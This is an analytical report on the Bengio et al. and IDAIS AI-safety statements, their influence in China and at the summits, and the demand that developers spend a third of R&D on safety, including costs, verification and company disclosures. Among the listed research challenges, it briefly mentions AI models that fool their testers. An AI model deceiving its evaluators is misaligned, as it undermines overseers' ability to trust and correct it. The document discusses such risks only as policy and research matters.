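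However, the two texts may not have led to Bengio's appointment. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the UK had proposed such a report, with an international panel of academics, in papers accompanying the October draft. Bengio's Turing Award and seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Body would have qualified him without either text. His new position did make it easier for his views to reach governments afterwards.

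### Standing in China

The effect was slower in China. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, Singer and colleagues argue that international forums and publications made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. They count the Ditchley statement among the early signs of concern and treat the Bletchley summit as the turning point. After Britain and the US announced safety institutes, a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted one too.

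Setting up a Chinese institute took more than a year. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, who had signed the Ditchley statement, spoke on the subject, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. In July the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising and regulating AI safety among its goals. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris in February 2025, and its members called it China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI. All three had signed at least one of the two texts.

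But Chinese concern about AI control is older than any of these meetings. Singer and colleagues trace it to scientists in the late 2010s, and in 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Singer and colleagues also found that the new association mainly represents China abroad and showed few signs of testing Chinese models. The Party may have backed it largely to gain a place in international talks. Guest, who co-wrote the handbook on dialogues, is not a detached observer. His study makes a good case that international contact mattered in China, but it cannot separate the effect of the Ditchley statement from the effects of the summit and the foreign institutes, which were probably more important.

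### Present harms

Some researchers thought the debate was drawing attention to the wrong dangers. The University of Oxford collected several of their reactions to the summit in *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse to avoid regulating" the known harms of existing systems. Lulu Shi, an Oxford lecturer in education, objected that talk of extinction "leads the focus away from very real and already existing risks", such as surveillance that punishes marginalised groups. Heloise Stevance, a fellow in AI and science, called self-replication and AI sentience "closer to sci-fi than real life" and was more worried about a few companies controlling tools built on the work of many.

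They were criticising the summit and the wider debate, not the paper or the Ditchley statement, but their objection also applies to the paper, which lists self-replication among the capabilities to test for. Bengio and colleagues had anticipated this objection in the preprint. They named misinformation and discrimination as harms already evident, and wrote of present and future risks that "this is not a question of either/or". They argued that the two kinds of risk often have similar causes and solutions, so the same investment in regulation and safety would help with both. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley came to much the same view. Four British academies did too, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*.

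This reply is right about what governments can do, but Mittelstadt was complaining about what they were doing. Britain had built a summit around frontier AI while declining to regulate AI of any kind. The scientists were not to blame for that, since they had asked for strict laws. But those laws would not have helped Shi's marginalised groups much, because the paper concentrates on frontier AI, and a surveillance system can do a lot of harm without being close to the frontier. The objection applies more to the Ditchley statement than to the paper, because the statement's signatories mention misinformation but not discrimination.

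Biden's order, issued in the same week as the summit, supports the scientists' side. It dealt with discrimination, jobs and safety together, so attention to extreme risks did not have to displace the other issues. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who criticised the summit, considered the order "a much more successful effort". Stevance's label also now fits some of the risks less well, because the AI break-ins that prompted the open letter of October 2026 were real.

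### A second appeal before Seoul

Bengio and colleagues again timed publication to an AI summit in 2024. The *Science* version came out on 20 May, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul, as the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) noted. Five of the paper's authors belonged to the institute, a Canadian AI research centre.

The appeal to leaders was similar, but in a University of Oxford press release the authors now also complained that leaders had made insufficient progress since Bletchley. They compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medicines. Philip Torr, one of the authors, wanted governments "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Russell repeated what he had told Reuters seven months earlier,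 that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies.

No IDAIS statement accompanied the paper this time, but the date was still well chosen. At Bletchley, governments had put off proof of safety and binding rules until the summits in South Korea and France. The revised paper, with its new section on safety cases, reached those governments just before the South Korea summit.

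## What would spending one third on safety mean, and has anyone done it?

No AI developer has published figures showing that it spends a third of its research and development budget on safety, and the few available figures suggest that developers spend much less. Compliance would be hard to check because the scientists never settled what counts as safety spending, and their wording changed between texts.

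### The wordings

In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on "safety and ethical use". A week later, in the statement that CHAI published, the Ditchley signatories asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of a third of their AI R&D on "AI safety". They left out ethical use, which could have covered work on discrimination, for example. They separately asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". A government that paid a company to do safety research could count the money toward the preprint's target but not toward the Ditchley one. The Chinese text of the Ditchley statement is slightly narrower than the English because it limits the developers' third to safety research.

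*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* proposes that the money go "towards addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The challenges include overseeing models that can fool their testers, understanding how models work inside, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. An auditor could check spending against this list, but the phrase "ensuring AI safety and ethical use" keeps the preprint's open-ended purpose, so a company could still count work that is not on the list.

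| Text | Who pays | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, October 2023 | Major technology companies, public funders | At least a third of AI R&D budgets | Safety and ethical use |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Leading developers | At least a third of AI R&D | AI safety |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Governments | At least the same proportion | Academic and non-profit research on safety and governance |
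| Beijing, March 2024 | Developers, government funders | At least a third of AI R&D budgets | Safety |
| *Science* version, May 2024 | Major technology companies, public funders | At least a third of AI R&D budgets | Listed research problems, safety and ethical use |
| Venice, September 2024 | States, philanthropists, companies | "A significant fraction" of global AI R&D spending | Independent research on safety and verification |

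### Where the figure came from and where it went

Bengio and colleagues do not explain why they chose a third. The only source they cite for the demand is a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety, which is about research and not budgets. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, reported for the Canadian news site The Logic that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, or a dollar for safety for every dollar spent on making AI more capable. A third may have been the most that 24 authors could agree on, though this is a guess.

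The Beijing signatories repeated the figure in March 2024, and some of them worked for companies that would have to pay. IDAIS's list of signatories includes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

Six months later, the Venice signatories no longer named a figure or asked each company to reserve part of its own budget. According to the IDAIS text, they wanted global funds for independent research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI R&D spending. Industry pressure does not obviously explain the change, since company executives had already signed the Beijing text. One practical advantage of an independent fund is that nobody has to decide which of a company's own projects count as safety.

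The one-third figure does not appear to have been used again. Neither the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement nor Tsinghua University's summary of the London declaration mentions a share of spending.

### What a third would cost

A hypothetical company that spends $9 billion a year on AI R&D would need to spend $3 billion of that on safety. If it now spends 3 per cent, or $270 million, it would need to increase its safety spending about elevenfold.

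If the company's total budget stays at $9 billion, spending a third on safety means cutting everything else from $8.73 billion to $6 billion, or by 31 per cent. If it keeps its other spending at $8.73 billion, it would need to spend about $4.4 billion on safety rather than $3 billion, because the new safety money also raises the total, to about $13.1 billion.

Bengio and colleagues call a third "comparable" to what the same organisations spend on AI capabilities. But in the example, $3 billion for safety leaves $6 billion, and if all of that goes to capabilities, safety gets only half as much. They may have meant that the two amounts are of the same order of magnitude. Or they may have assumed that some R&D, such as fitting a finished model into a product, is neither safety nor capabilities work. If such work cost $3 billion, safety and capabilities would get equal amounts. They don't say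 which reading is right. If all R&D were either safety or capabilities work, equal spending would require $4.5 billion for safety, the one-to-one ratio that Bengio and Hinton had favoured earlier.

The 3 per cent in the example is also invented. Bengio and colleagues write that safety accounts for an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications, but its share of money could be well above or below that. A paper by one theorist may cost a few months' salary. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to develop, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its technical report counts as one publication. Companies also keep much of their work secret. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor to AI research in a Georgetown University count, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

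### What counts as safety spending

Much safety work also makes products better. Developers pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. This teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers will pay for. Tests for dangerous capabilities also measure how good a model is. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help engineers find ordinary faults. Security keeps both terrorists and competitors from stealing a model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of companies' research and their incentives to do it, treats such extra benefits as a reason to support a line of research. They also make a spending quota harder to check, because the same work could count as safety or as product development.

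Suppose the invented company also spends $1 billion on human feedback, which it has so far booked as product development. If it reclassified all of this as safety, its safety share would rise from 3 to 14 per cent without any change in the company's work.

The share a company devotes to safety can also vary greatly depending on whether it counts money, staff or computing power. A company might have a large share of its researchers in safety but devote little of its computing power to it, because safety researchers who mostly write and analyse need few chips, while one large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months.

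Computing power is the easiest of the three for an outsider to observe. The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But telling safety research from capability research is harder, and even genuine safety research can make AI more capable.

### Objections and replies

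Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, accepts that safety and capability research overlap. An obvious way for a company to evade a quota would therefore be to relabel capability research as safety research. The group proposes a minimum share of computing for *transparent* safety research, so that outsiders can see what a company has counted. Transparency would expose the crudest relabelling, but someone would still have to decide whether to count work that serves both purposes, such as training models on human feedback.

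Another objection is that spending is a poor measure of results. Gan's economic model shows how large the difference could be. In it, a developer starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. The speed at which it learns about safety is

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5),

where s is safety's percentage of all computing. At 5 per cent the speed is 1. At 10 per cent it is only 1.2, because the formula assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and that the rest has diminishing returns.

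Gan does not test the one-third demand, but the model's equations can be applied to it. Research as a whole takes 55 per cent of computing, so a third of that is about 18 per cent. Safety research would then get 3.7 times as much computing power and learn about 1.5 times as fast. These figures depend on assumed rather than measured returns, but the direction is plausible, and it suggests that spending a third of the budget on safety would bring a far less than proportional gain in safety.

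Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a target for safety itself rather than for spending. His "45-degree law" holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, according to Concordia AI. This requires a way to measure safety, which is harder than counting money, and Bengio and colleagues argue that current tests cannot reliably rule out dangerous capabilities. They were also cautious about what the spending would achieve, writing that more research "may" reduce the risks and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. For public money, they suggested paying for results through prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a solution if someone develops it.

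A sudden elevenfold increase would also run into a shortage of people. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI. The invented company's $3 billion would be $7.5 million for each of them. The one-third demand covers much more than existential risk, so the shortage would be less extreme than that, but a company still could not hire thousands of experienced safety researchers in a year. The Beijing signatories saw more funding as the way to enlarge the field, and they also proposed visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and workshops. That answers the objection well if the money rises over several years, but none of the texts proposes such a schedule.

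Companies may also fear losing to rivals that ignore the quota. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that developers who lack reliable safety methods must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. The obvious response is to require every company to meet the quota, but neither the US nor China has adopted it.

Gan's equations also give a rough estimate of how much time a company would lose by complying alone. If all the extra computing for safety came from capability research, a developer that would otherwise reach its goal in 18 months would take 1.8 months longer. That delay would erase a one-month lead, but the leader would stay ahead if, as the AI Futures Project assumes, a rival needed about a year to catch up.

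The company could avoid the delay by taking the computing from its customers. Making safety a third of all research this way would mean cutting customers' share from 45 to 25 per cent. By Gan's measure, they would lose about a quarter of the value they would have received in those 18 months, while Gan caps this loss at 11.5 per cent in the main comparisons. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how safety research works sacrifices little value, unless that research also speeds up capabilities, in which case the size of the loss depends partly on what counts as safety.

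Some people reject the demand because they think safety already gets enough attention. According to Semafor, effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, think the risks are overblown. Semafor adds that 30,000 safety papers in five years is a lot for such a young technology, and asks how many papers on car safety came before the Model T. That comparison can also support the case for early safety research, since many people died on the roads before car safety became a serious field of research. Semafor does support part of what the scientists wanted, arguing that strict regulation makes little sense without far more grant money and computing power for academics.

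### What companies have promised and disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, three months before the preprint. It pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Because this was a fixed amount, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall from 20 per cent to 1.25 per cent after four years.

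Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team that was to use the pledged computing power, left OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. After US senators asked about the pledge, Altman restated it in August 2024 as at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company". That promise is much easier to keep, because it can include work OpenAI would have done anyway to make its products safe to sell. OpenAI has not published an account showing whether it kept either version.

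The most useful recent figure comes from Gan, who reports, based on Anthropic's own disclosures, that safety took about 6 per cent of the company's research computing in a single week of 2026. A third would be more than five times as much. The figure measures only computing, so the share of money or staff could be higher. It also depends on what Anthropic classes as safety.

In its October 2026 securities filing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also states that demand has historically exceeded supply. Until the company can get more computing power, any extra for safety has to come from another use, which helps explain why safety's share is hard to raise.

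The Future of Life Institute, headed by Ditchley signatory Max Tegmark, grades leading developers on their policies and practices in its AI Safety Index, but not on the share of their budgets that goes to safety. To show that it met the one-third demand, a company would have to publish its total AI R&D budget for a full year, the part it spent on safety, and the rules it used to classify projects. No leading developer has done so.

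By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments that include having safety teams and testing their models, according to Concordia AI. Concordia considers the published examples of how companies carry these out fairly generic, so a reader could not tell from them whether a company spends 1 per cent or 30 per cent on safety.

### Public and philanthropic money

Governments have also promised more research without adopting the one-third figure. According to Concordia AI, the action plan released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 called for more investment in interpretability, transparency and safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of AI scientists from several regions, called for "accelerated investment" to keep pace with commercial development, a request that almost any increase in funding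 would meet.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts safety research into detailed areas, such as assessing the risk of losing control and verifying that a system works as specified. A government that wanted to enforce a quota could use such a list to decide which projects count as safety research, although work with two uses would still cause disputes.

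Government funding announced for specific programmes is small beside company budgets. Britain's Alignment Project, led by the country's AI Security Institute, offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government. OpenAI and Microsoft have since joined it. The project shows that governments and companies will pay for outside research, as the Ditchley and Venice signatories wanted, but it doesn't show what share of their budgets they spend on it. No major public funder has shown that a third of its AI research money goes to safety.

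Philanthropists fund some of the independent work. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that they provide about $1 for safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities. It blames this gap more on how money is allocated than on a shortage of money. If everything outside safety went to capabilities, the one-third demand would mean spending $1 on safety for every $2 on capabilities. The real gap is smaller than these two ratios suggest, because the Forum's estimate excludes safety spending by companies and governments.
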